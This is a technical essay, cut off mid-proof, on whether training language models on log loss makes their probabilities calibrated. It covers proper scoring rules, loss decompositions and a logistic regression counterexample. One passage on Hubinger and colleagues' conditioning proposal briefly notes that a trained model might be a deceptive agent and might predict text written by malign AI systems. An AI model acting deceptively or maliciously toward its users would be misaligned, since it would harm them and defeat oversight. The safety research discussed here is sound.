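# Log loss and calibration in language models: the argument that one yields the other, and where it fails

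## Calibration, log loss and next-token prediction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. In the first stage of building one, developers adjust the program until it gives high probability to text that people have written. They measure progress by log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability the model gave to the actual text shrinks. Statisticians value log loss because a forecaster who wants a low average penalty does best by stating the true probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that rain falls on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast.

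These facts suggest that training on log loss should produce a calibrated model, but the inference holds only under some conditions. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) describe the inference as a popular belief in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They point out that the usual reasoning for it concerns the best of all possible predictors, whereas training searches a restricted set of predictors and finds only an approximate optimum. Identifying when the inference holds requires exact definitions of its terms.

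### What a language model computes

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. For any opening stretch of text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. To write a passage, software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

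A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Suppose the text is "It rained today", each word is one token, and the model gives "It" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, "rained" 0.01 after "It", and "today" 0.1 after "It rained". The whole text then has probability 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00002. These products are tiny for any text of ordinary length, which is one reason people work with their logarithms.

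Conversely, any probability distribution over whole texts determines the next-token probabilities after every opening that can occur. A next-token predictor and a probability distribution over texts are therefore two descriptions of the same object. Kalai and colleagues use this equivalence to answer people who blame a model's errors on generating text one word at a time. They write that, computation aside, generating text this way is no more significant than the fact that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

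In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a corpus, a very large collection of documents. The theory treats the corpus as a sample from the training distribution, which is the whole process that produced it: people writing, websites publishing, and developers choosing which pages to collect, which to filter out and how to cut the rest into tokens. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares this process to a camera that turns the state of the world into data, with the model predicting what the camera will show. On this picture, the "true probability" of a next token is how often that token follows the same context in text from the same source. This may differ a good deal from the probability that the resulting sentence is true.

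### Log loss and proper scoring rules

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what occurred. If q is the forecast and y the outcome, then

log loss = −ln q(y).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is measured in nats. It is 0 if the forecast gave probability 1 to what happened, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The penalty is infinite if the forecast gave probability zero, so a model should give nonzero probability to every text that might turn up. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. For "It rained today" these are 3.91, 4.61 and 2.30, which add up to 10.82. Pretraining minimises the average penalty over the corpus, which is a finite sample from the training distribution. Ideally it would minimise the expected penalty over the whole distribution.

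A scoring rule is any formula that assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if nobody can lower the expected penalty by stating anything other than the true probabilities. Write S(q, p) for the expected penalty of forecast q when outcomes really follow the probabilities p. Then the rule is proper if

S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every q and p,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. Log loss is strictly proper, by a short proof.

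Suppose that in the training distribution, the words "I take my coffee with" are followed by "milk" 60 percent of the time, "sugar" 30 percent and "cream" 10 percent. The table compares these true probabilities with a timid forecast and an exaggerated one. It gives the log loss for each, along with the linear penalty, a rule that looks just as reasonable and equals one minus the probability given to the actual next token.

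| Forecast for milk, sugar, cream | Expected log loss | Expected linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (the truth) | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (timid) | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 (exaggerated) | 1.21 | 0.43 |

Under log loss, the true probabilities score best, and the exaggerated forecast scores worse than one that gives every token probability one third. Under the linear penalty, the exaggerated forecast beats the other two, and a forecaster who gave "milk" probability 1 would have an average penalty of only 0.40. The linear penalty is not proper, because it rewards overstated probabilities. This is why the argument about calibration starts from log loss and not from a general idea that training makes predictions good.

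The idea comes from weather forecasting and statistics and is much older than language models. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier in 1950 with the first attempt to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and cite Good (1952) for the logarithmic score. Brier's score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also strictly proper. The term "proper" seems to have come later, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Gneiting and Raftery's formulas have the opposite sign to log loss because they treat the score as a reward that the forecaster tries to raise. Minimising log loss is also the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method in statistics for fitting a probability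 model to data.

### Dawid's weather forecaster

The classic account of calibration is by the statistician Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. He imagines a forecaster who states a probability of rain every day over a very long period. Pick out all the days on which the forecast was close to some value, say 30 percent, and count how often it rained on them. Repeat this for every value and plot the observed frequency against the forecast. If the points lie on the diagonal, the forecaster is well calibrated. In symbols, for every value v that the forecaster uses,

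Pr(rain, given that the forecast was v) = v.

For a language model, positions in text take the place of days. If the model is calibrated, a token it gives a probability of 0.3 comes next about 30 percent of the time. In practice, forecasts rarely match exactly, so people usually group similar ones into bins, though some measures, such as the smooth calibration error, don't use bins.

Dawid liked this criterion because it doesn't require anyone to specify the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. This also helps with text. Most long openings occur only once in a corpus, so we cannot check a forecast against repeats of the same opening. Calibration instead pools all the different openings that led to the same forecast. It is therefore always relative to some collection of cases, and a forecaster who is calibrated in Denver may be badly calibrated in Mumbai.

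A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose it rains in a town on 300 days out of 1,000. Ada looks up the yearly average and forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day. Ben studies the sky. On 250 of the days he forecasts 90 percent, and it rains on 225 of them. On the other 750 he forecasts 10 percent, and it rains on 75. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ada's forecasts are of almost no use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since they never change. Dawid mentions a forecaster like Ada to show that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, and he treats it as a minimal requirement. Gneiting and Raftery similarly describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible, meaning as concentrated on particular outcomes as possible, while keeping them calibrated.

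A language model could behave like Ada by ignoring the opening text and always giving each token its overall frequency in the training distribution. Its next-token probabilities would be calibrated, but it would write gibberish.

DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, places all calibrated experts between a perfect forecaster, who says only 0 or 1 and is always right, and a "useless forecaster", who only repeats the probability you already had. He calls one expert at least as refined as another if you could imitate the second expert's forecasts by adding random noise to the first's. Anyone would then rather hear the first, whatever decision they face. Ben is more refined than Ada in this sense, and his average log loss is also lower, at 0.33 nats a day compared with her 0.61.

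A third forecaster, Cleo, reads the sky as well as Ben but overstates her confidence. She says "99 percent" whenever Ben says 90, and "1 percent" whenever he says 10. She is badly calibrated, because it stays dry on one in ten of the days when she gives a 99 percent chance of rain. Her average log loss is 0.47, which is worse than Ben's but better than Ada's, so a miscalibrated forecaster can beat a calibrated one on log loss. Log loss depends both on how well a forecaster distinguishes rainy days from dry ones and on how closely the stated probabilities match how often it rains, so a low log loss does not show that a forecaster is calibrated. If training on log loss yields calibrated models, it must be because training removes errors like Cleo's, which she could fix without learning anything new about the weather.

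Dawid also proved a theorem that readers sometimes confuse with the claim about log loss. He showed that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The theorem is about what the forecaster must believe and doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will actually be calibrated. Dawid found the result troubling because no realistic forecaster should be that sure.

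### Base models and post-trained models

Everything so far concerns base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A base model continues text in the manner of its training distribution, so it may answer a question with more questions if that is how such pages tend to continue. The assistants that the public uses have also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into one that follows instructions. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining GPT-4 to predict the next token in a document and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from human judgements of the answers.

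The inference from log loss to calibration applies primarily to base models. It may not hold for models trained further on a reward, because a reward need not be a proper scoring rule.

### Why people want the probabilities to be right

The most direct reason is that people read a model's probabilities as confidences. This is simple on a multiple-choice question, where the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D amount to a forecast of the right answer, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Open questions are harder because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different tokens.

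*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested two OpenAI models on multiple-choice practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam and compared the probability of each chosen answer with how often it was correct. Among the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93 percent were correct. Among those to which the older GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability, only 55 percent were correct.

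A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to correct a model's confidences after training, cautions that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

The second reason comes from AI safety. Hubinger and his co-authors ask whether people could get useful work out of very capable models by treating them purely as predictors. Their method is conditioning. They argue that when you write a prompt, you are in effect asking what text would follow if the prompt had appeared in the training data. For example, you could give the model a record of a researcher starting a project, ask for a record dated one year later, and read the predicted result. To get this right, the model has to work out what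 probably happened in between.

The conditions are always observations, not facts about the world. One can condition on the camera showing a diamond in the vault, but not on the diamond being there. The camera could show the same image if a thief had put a picture in front of the lens. The model can also draw unexpected inferences from an observation. In the paper's example, the observation is a report that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while a model with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

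Hubinger and colleagues think that conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of language models, but they acknowledge that this rests on assumptions. They list other things a trained model might be besides a predictor, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent. They also say that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, we cannot safely do anything with it, because its behaviour away from the training distribution could be arbitrary. Ordinary calibration may not be enough to address this, because the prompts of interest describe situations that are rare or absent in the corpus, and a model can be calibrated on average over ordinary text while its forecasts for such prompts are far off.

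Even a perfectly calibrated language model could give a user the kind of text a malign AI system would write. A prompt about future research may lead the model to predict text written by other AI systems, some of them malign, and the user who asked for research may have no way to tell.

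## The argument that the best predictor under log loss is calibrated

The true probability distribution has the lowest expected log loss of any forecast, and it is calibrated. Both claims have short proofs. It is harder to determine how badly calibrated a model can be when its loss is only close to the lowest possible.

### Why the truth has the lowest expected loss

Suppose outcomes follow the probabilities p and the forecast is q. The expected log loss is

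S(q, p) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits this into two terms:

S(q, p) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), with

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)].

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution p, the average loss of a forecaster who states p itself. It measures how unpredictable the outcomes are and is the same for every forecast. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, is the extra loss from stating q instead. Its average over all cases is the model's excess loss. In the coffee example, the entropy is 0.90 nats, so the excess loss is 0.20 nats for the timid forecast and 0.31 for the exaggerated one.

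To show that log loss is strictly proper, we need to show that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p. For any positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = q(y)/p(y) and sum over the outcomes that can happen:

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the p(y) sum to one and the q(y) sum to at most one. Equality requires q(y) = p(y) for every outcome that can happen, so only the true distribution minimizes expected loss.

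Suppose an event happens 70 percent of the time and a model always forecasts 90 percent. The model's log loss is 0.105 nats when the event happens and 2.303 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.765. A forecast of 70 percent would average 0.611, so the exaggeration adds about 0.154 nats per forecast. A forecast of 50 percent is just as far from the true frequency but adds only 0.082 nats. Log loss penalizes exaggeration more because the loss is so large when a confident forecast turns out wrong.

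The second step, that the true distribution is calibrated, is easier. "Milk" follows 30 percent of all the openings after which its true probability is 0.3, because it follows each of them 30 percent of the time. The same reasoning works for only the openings from recipes, or only those written in 1998. The true distribution is therefore calibrated within any group of openings, which is much more than Dawid required of his weather forecaster.

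### The same objective for tokens and documents

Language models are trained to predict one token at a time, but under log loss this is the same objective as predicting whole documents. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so the total over a corpus is the same whether we add it up by token or by document. Developers usually report the average per token, which is this total divided by the number of tokens in the corpus. The model can't change the number of tokens, so the same model minimizes both the average and the total.

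The excess loss on documents is also the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between the true and predicted next-token probabilities. Small errors per token can therefore produce large errors on documents. An excess of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 1,000-token document. The model then typically gives such a document a probability about 500 million times smaller than the true one, even though its predictions for individual tokens look almost perfect.

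In both versions, the openings come from real text. The loss does not depend on the model's forecasts after openings that never occur in the training distribution, so the proof does not constrain those forecasts.

### Splitting the excess loss

The excess can be large even when a model is perfectly calibrated, as it was for the forecaster Ada, who said 30 percent every day. We can separate her fault from Cleo's by applying the identity from the proof a second time.

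Group together all the cases in which the model made the same forecast q. Let c be the distribution of what actually happened in that group. Within the group, the outcomes follow c, so the average loss is H(c) + KL(c‖q). The second term is zero exactly when outcomes match the forecast, which is the definition of calibration. The first term may still exceed the true entropy, because the group may lump together cases with different true probabilities. If p is the true distribution in each single case, the average gap between H(c) and H(p) is the average of KL(p‖c). Averaging over everything,

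expected loss = average H(p) + average KL(c‖q) + average KL(p‖c).

The first term is the unavoidable loss. The second is the excess loss from miscalibration, and the third is the excess loss from failing to tell different cases apart.

Suppose the sky contains all the information there is about rain, and Ben reads it perfectly. A fourth forecaster, Dan, forecasts a 60 percent chance of rain every day, although it rains on only 30 percent of days. The forecasters' losses, in nats per day to three decimal places, split as follows.

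| Forecaster | Unavoidable loss | Calibration part | Cost of not telling days apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (90 or 10 percent) | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Cleo (99 or 1 percent) | 0.325 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.470 |
| Ada (always 30 percent) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.611 |
| Dan (always 60 percent) | 0.325 | 0.184 | 0.286 | 0.795 |

Meteorologists had long used a split of this kind for the Brier score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that it holds for every strictly proper rule when there are finitely many outcomes. The three-part form above follows Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, who use it to explain what recalibration can achieve. Recalibration means converting a model's forecasts into better ones without looking at the cases again, for example by reading Cleo's "99 percent"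 as 90. It can remove only the calibration part. Recalibration could make Dan's forecasts match Ada's, but he would have to look at the sky to match Ben's.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also stress that the unavoidable loss depends on what the forecaster can see. For a language model, it is the uncertainty that remains given the opening text. Someone who also knew the author could predict the next word better, so their unavoidable loss would be lower.

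The split needs care with language models because a next-token forecast is a list of perhaps 100,000 probabilities, and two different openings will almost never produce exactly the same list. Each group then holds a single opening, so c equals p and the whole excess counts as calibration error. Calibration in this strict sense is nearly the same as giving the true probabilities for every opening. People usually use a weaker definition that groups openings by the probability of a single token, as in the earlier example of tokens given a probability of 0.3.

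### A cap on calibration error

None of the terms in the split can be negative, so the calibration part is at most the whole excess. To turn this into a statement about probabilities, we can use Pinsker's inequality. For a yes/no event with true probability p and forecast q, it states that

KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

To prove it, hold p fixed and let g(q) be the left side minus the right side. The slope of g is

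(q − p) × [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4].

The product q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, so the bracket is never negative. Hence g falls as q rises towards p, reaches its minimum of zero at q = p, and rises beyond it. In the 70 percent example, the inequality implies that a forecast of 50 or 90 percent adds at least 0.08 nats to the expected loss. The actual increases were 0.082 and 0.154, so the bound is almost exact for the first forecast and loose for the second.

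Now take a language model and a yes/no question about the next token, such as whether it is "milk". Merging all the other tokens into "not milk" cannot increase the divergence, so the excess on the yes/no question is no larger than the model's excess on the full vocabulary. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average of (p − q)² to half the excess. Since the average size of an error is at most the square root of the average squared error,

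average |p − q| ≤ √(excess/2).

Pooling all the openings that received the same forecast can't increase the average error, so the same cap applies to the average calibration error. If the excess log loss is 0.02 nats per token, the average calibration error is at most 0.1. Halving that cap to 0.05 requires cutting the excess to a quarter, or 0.005 nats.

A model whose expected log loss is close enough to the minimum must be nearly calibrated. The converse is false, because a perfectly calibrated model can still have a log loss far above the minimum.

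### The true entropy of text is unknown

To use the cap, we need to know the excess, which is the model's loss minus the entropy of the text. We can measure the loss, but nobody knows the entropy. A model's loss on real text is an upper limit on the entropy, so each better model lowers the limit without showing how much further the loss could fall.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, looked for signs that this limit was levelling off. Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and took the results to suggest that the entropy per character stops falling once the reader has seen about 100 characters. The researchers measured the average loss of four openly available or self-trained models as the opening grew longer. On ordinary web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. On poems, it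 seemed to approach a plateau. The web results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character of a long enough text falls to zero, but they don't establish it.

Another way to estimate the entropy is to train models of many sizes and extrapolate the loss to an infinitely large model with infinite data. The best-known attempt is the 2022 study behind Chinchilla, a language model built by DeepMind. Its formula is

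loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain. The original study's fit gave E = 1.6934. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from a published chart and got 1.8172. They traced the disagreement mainly to an optimiser that had stopped too early in the original work. The two estimates differ by 0.12, six times the excess of 0.02 in the example above. Even the standard error of the new estimate, 0.03, is larger than that excess.

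*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with Pythia, a family of openly released models. Leaving E out of the fit changed the estimated rate at which loss falls with model size by nearly a factor of two.

We can estimate the cap for current models from a rough figure for the entropy. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) puts the entropy of recent English web pages between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. On the same pages, the largest model in the openly released Delphi family, with 9.7 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Its tokens average about 4.9 bytes, so its excess loss is between 0.55 and 0.92 nats per token. This caps its average error at between 0.53 and 0.68, which is almost useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Models like this one may be well calibrated, but their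 excess loss isn't low enough to guarantee it.

A more direct approach is to recalibrate a model and see how much its loss falls. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this for 45 openly released base models, using correction functions that took only the model's forecast as input, not the text. The simplest adjusted one number for the whole model, and the most flexible was a small neural network. On held-out text, no correction lowered the loss by more than 0.34 percent. This suggests most of the excess comes from failing to tell cases apart and little from errors like Cleo's. But the gain from a particular correction is only a lower limit on the calibration part, so a better correction might have lowered the loss further.

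Calibration also has a consequence that we can check without knowing the true entropy. If outcomes follow the forecast q whenever the model gives q, then the expected loss in those cases is H(q), the entropy of the forecast. A calibrated model's average loss therefore equals the average entropy of its forecasts. Ada's loss and the entropy of her forecasts are both 0.611. Cleo's forecasts have an entropy of only 0.056, far below her loss of 0.470, which indicates overconfidence. Scheibner and his co-authors compared loss and forecast entropy on real text. For three of their four models, the two quantities agreed closely when the opening was long. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the entropy was consistently lower than the loss. Agreement is necessary for calibration but doesn't prove it, because overconfidence in some places can cancel underconfidence in others.

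### Other strictly proper rules

The basic argument holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just log loss. Each rule has its own version of entropy and divergence, and the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. For the Brier score on a yes/no event with true probability p and predicted probability q, the excess expected loss is (p − q)². Predicting either 90 or 50 percent when the true probability is 70 percent adds 0.04 to the expected loss. The link to calibration error is more direct than for log loss because it doesn't need an inequality like Pinsker's.

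Log loss and the Brier score differ in how they penalize imperfect forecasts. Suppose an event happens 10 percent of the time, and one model predicts 1 percent while another predicts 25 percent. The first model has the better expected Brier score, 0.008 above the minimum compared with 0.023 for the second. The second has the better expected log loss, 0.072 above the minimum compared with 0.144 for the first. The true probability minimizes both scores, but if a model can't reach it, the choice of rule affects which errors remain after training. Log loss penalizes probabilities that are too close to zero much more heavily. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics regard this as a flaw, because a tiny change in a forecast near zero can cause a huge change in the penalty.

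Log loss is also the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Shao and colleagues credit the proof to Bernardo in 1979. The result applies when there are at least three possible outcomes, since with two outcomes the probability of one determines the other. Locality makes it possible to score whole documents, because log loss needs only the probability of the document being scored. The Brier score also depends on the model's probabilities for every other possible document. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute that score.

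Shao and colleagues got around this by applying other rules to each token separately. The result is still strictly proper, since the total is lowest when every next-token distribution is right, but it is no longer equivalent to scoring whole documents with the same rule. They trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the Euclidean length of the probability vector. Log loss gave the fastest progress and the best results, and the Brier score did worst. However, further training existing models with one of the other rules often improved their output. The tests measured how closely the output matched reference texts, not calibration, but they show that rules with the same ideal solution can produce noticeably different models.

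### What the argument assumes

The proofs show that the best predictor is calibrated, and that a predictor with a small enough excess loss is nearly calibrated on average. Concluding that a particular language model gives trustworthy probabilities when people use it also requires the following premises.

1. The model family contains the true distribution or something close to it. Without this, even logistic regression, a standard statistical method fitted by minimising log loss, can be badly miscalibrated, as Błasiok and colleagues show.

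2. A low loss on the training corpus means a low loss on new text. The proofs concern the expected loss over the whole training distribution, but a model could also lower its loss on the corpus by memorising documents. Błasiok and colleagues set this problem aside, noting that many large language models see each piece of text only once.

3. Calibration on average covers the cases people care about, although an average over all text can hide large errors on a rare topic.

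4. The events of interest are ones that the loss scores. Log loss scores the wording of text, whereas a user usually wants to know whether an answer is correct.

5. The software uses the probabilities as trained. In practice, developers often adjust the probabilities before drawing a token, and the model then continues its own writing instead of a person's.

6. The data stay the same, so that users' prompts resemble the text in the corpus and the world still resembles what that text described.

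7. The objective stays the same, whereas post-training often replaces log loss with a reward.

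## Model families too limited to contain the truth

A model family is the set of all forecasting rules that a design can produce as its parameters vary. Training on log loss searches this set for the member with the lowest loss. If the set contains the true distribution, training can find it, and the result is calibrated. Otherwise, the member with the lowest loss may be badly calibrated, even when another member is perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues show this with a two-parameter example.

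### Logistic regression on two overlapping groups

Logistic regression forecasts a yes/no outcome from measured features. With a single feature x, it computes t = ax + b and turns t into a probability:

v = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here t is the logit of the forecast v, the logarithm of the odds v/(1 − v). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 to about 0.88. Training sets the slope a and the intercept b to minimise log loss.

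In the example, half of all cases have label 0, with x values spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with x values spread evenly between −1 and 3. Every case below −1 has label 0, and every case above 1 has label 1. Half of all cases lie between −1 and 1, where the two labels are equally common. The true probability of label 1 therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 at x = −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at x = 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve.

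The example is symmetric about zero, so the best intercept is 0. The expected log loss for slope a is then

L(a) = ¼ ∫ ln(1 + e^(−ax)) dx, with x running from −1 to 3.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

∫₀¹ x tanh(ax/2) dx = ∫₁³ x/(1 + e^(ax)) dx,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The left side is the cost of making the curve steeper, which comes from exaggerated forecasts in the overlap. The right side is the benefit, which comes from the cases outside it, where the label is certain. The left side rises with a and the right side falls, so there is only one solution. Numerically it is a ≈ 1.447, where both sides are about 0.219.

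| x | True probability of label 1 | Forecast of the best logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Just below x = 1, the model assigns probability 0.81 to an event that happens half the time. On average, its forecast is off by 0.12. More data would not help, because the model is already its family's best fit to the whole distribution.

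The family also contains exactly one perfectly calibrated forecaster. With a = 0 and b = 0, the model forecasts 0.5 everywhere, and label 1 occurs half the time. A nonzero slope gives each x its own forecast, so calibration would require every forecast to equal the true probability, which is impossible because no logistic curve has two steps. The best logistic model is therefore miscalibrated, but its log loss is 0.424 nats, much lower than the constant forecast's 0.693. The true probabilities have a loss of 0.347.

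The previous section's split of the excess loss explains this preference. The logistic model's excess of 0.078 nats comes entirely from miscalibration, while the constant forecast's excess of 0.347 nats comes entirely from failing to tell cases apart. Minimising log loss minimises the sum of these two parts, and in a restricted family the lowest sum may include a good deal of miscalibration.

### Why the usual checks miss the error

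Minimizing log loss does not guarantee that logistic regression is well calibrated, though many people have believed that it does. An older edition of *Probability calibration*, part of the user guide to the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, stated that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes log-loss". Błasiok and his co-authors cite this claim and respond that it is not true in general. The current guide says only that logistic regression is "more likely" to return well calibrated predictions, and notes that the data in its illustration came from a mechanism that a logistic model can represent.

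The guide also mentions the balance property. When a logistic regression is fitted without a penalty on large slopes, its average forecast on the training data equals the overall frequency of the event. Both are 0.5 in the overlap example. This is a weak guarantee because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they do here. The forecasts are too high for inputs between 0 and 1 and below -1, and too low for inputs between -1 and 0 and above 1.

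A common test of calibration fits a second logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the first model's logit. The model passes if the fitted slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives examples of models that pass this test but are miscalibrated because they leave out a relevant term. The model in the overlap example would also pass. Its logit is a linear function of the input, and so is any linear function of that logit, so the second regression is limited to the same family as the first and can't improve on its fit.

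The same problem affects one of the standard recalibration methods. scikit-learn's "sigmoid" method fits a logistic curve to the model's output, while its "isotonic" method can fit any non-decreasing step function. In the overlap example, applying the sigmoid method to the logit would leave the forecasts unchanged. With enough data, the isotonic method would recover the two steps and hence the true probabilities.

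Logistic regression can also be miscalibrated when its family contains the truth. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression fitted to a finite sample without a penalty is overconfident even when a logistic model generated the data. When there are many examples per feature, this error is at most roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples, so it shrinks as the data grow, unlike the error in the overlap example.

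### No correction improves a calibrated forecaster

The logistic model's forecasts contain enough information to recover the true probabilities. Replacing forecasts below 0.19 with 0, those above 0.81 with 1, and the rest with 0.5 lowers the log loss from 0.424 to 0.347 without using x again. A rule like this, which replaces each forecast v with some κ(v), is called a post-processing function.

Błasiok and colleagues show that, under any strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function applied to its predictions lowers the expected loss.

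To prove this, we can group the cases by their forecast v. If the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases in each group. Since the loss is proper, no other forecast has a lower expected loss in that group. Replacing v with κ(v) therefore cannot lower the loss in any group, so it cannot lower the average loss.

Now suppose the forecaster is not calibrated. Let κ(v) be the actual frequency of the event among the cases with forecast v. If we replace each forecast v with κ(v), the loss falls in every group where the two differ, because the loss is strictly proper, and stays the same in the other groups. The groups where they differ make up a positive share of all cases, so the average loss falls too.

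Post-processing therefore helps Cleo but not Ada, whose forecasts are calibrated although her loss is higher. The theorem's condition is much weaker than requiring a model to be the best possible predictor. Nakkiran and colleagues call the general condition local loss optimality, meaning that no change from a given set of simple changes can reduce the model's loss.

The word "local" can mislead readers who know calculus, where a local minimum is a point at which no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. The logistic model with slope 1.447 is a local minimum in that sense and has the lowest loss in its family, but correcting its output lowers the loss further.

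Some simple families, such as decision trees, meet the condition automatically. A decision tree sorts cases by yes/no questions and gives every case at the same leaf the same forecast. Post-processing only changes the numbers at the leaves, so the result is another tree of the same shape. Once each leaf has the forecast that minimises the loss, the tree is calibrated, even if its questions are badly chosen.

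### The post-processing gap and smooth calibration error

Neural networks are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, since they cannot be expected to represent every correction, including ones with sudden jumps. But in practice a model only needs to be nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues consider only gentle corrections and ask how much these could lower the loss.

They write a correction as κ(v) = v + η(v), where the adjustment η varies slowly, meaning that it never changes by more than v does. If two forecasts differ by 0.01, their adjustments can differ by at most 0.01. The post-processing gap is

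gap = average (y − v)² − lowest average (y − κ(v))²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and the minimum runs over all gentle corrections that keep forecasts between 0 and 1. This version uses squared loss, which is the Brier score.

They compare the gap with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of

average (y − v)η(v)

over slowly varying functions η with values between −1 and 1. Here η plays the part of a critic who looks only at the forecast and bets on the direction of the error. If the forecasts are too low around 0.2 and too high around 0.8, the critic can profit by making η positive near 0.2 and negative near 0.8. The smooth calibration error is zero exactly when the forecaster is calibrated.

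Requiring η to vary slowly prevents tiny changes in the forecasts from causing large changes in the measured error. Suppose a forecaster says 0.499 on half of the days, when it never rains, and 0.501 on the other half, when it always rains. Grouping the days by exact forecast gives an average calibration error of 0.499, yet rounding both forecasts to 0.5 would make them perfectly calibrated. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005, because η can hardly change between 0.499 and 0.501.

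This also makes the smooth error a lenient measure. For the logistic model in the overlap example, it is only about 0.012, while the average error is 0.12 when each forecast is checked separately. The model's errors change sign at a forecast of 0.81, and a slowly varying critic cannot change sign quickly enough to pick up the errors on both sides. A small smooth error means that small changes to the forecasts would make them calibrated, but individual forecasts may still not be close to the frequency of the event.

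The main theorem of Błasiok and colleagues relates the two quantities for squared loss:

(smooth error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth error.

The proof expands a square. Adding η(v) to each forecast changes the squared loss from (y − v)² to

(y − v)² − 2(y − v)η(v) + η(v)².

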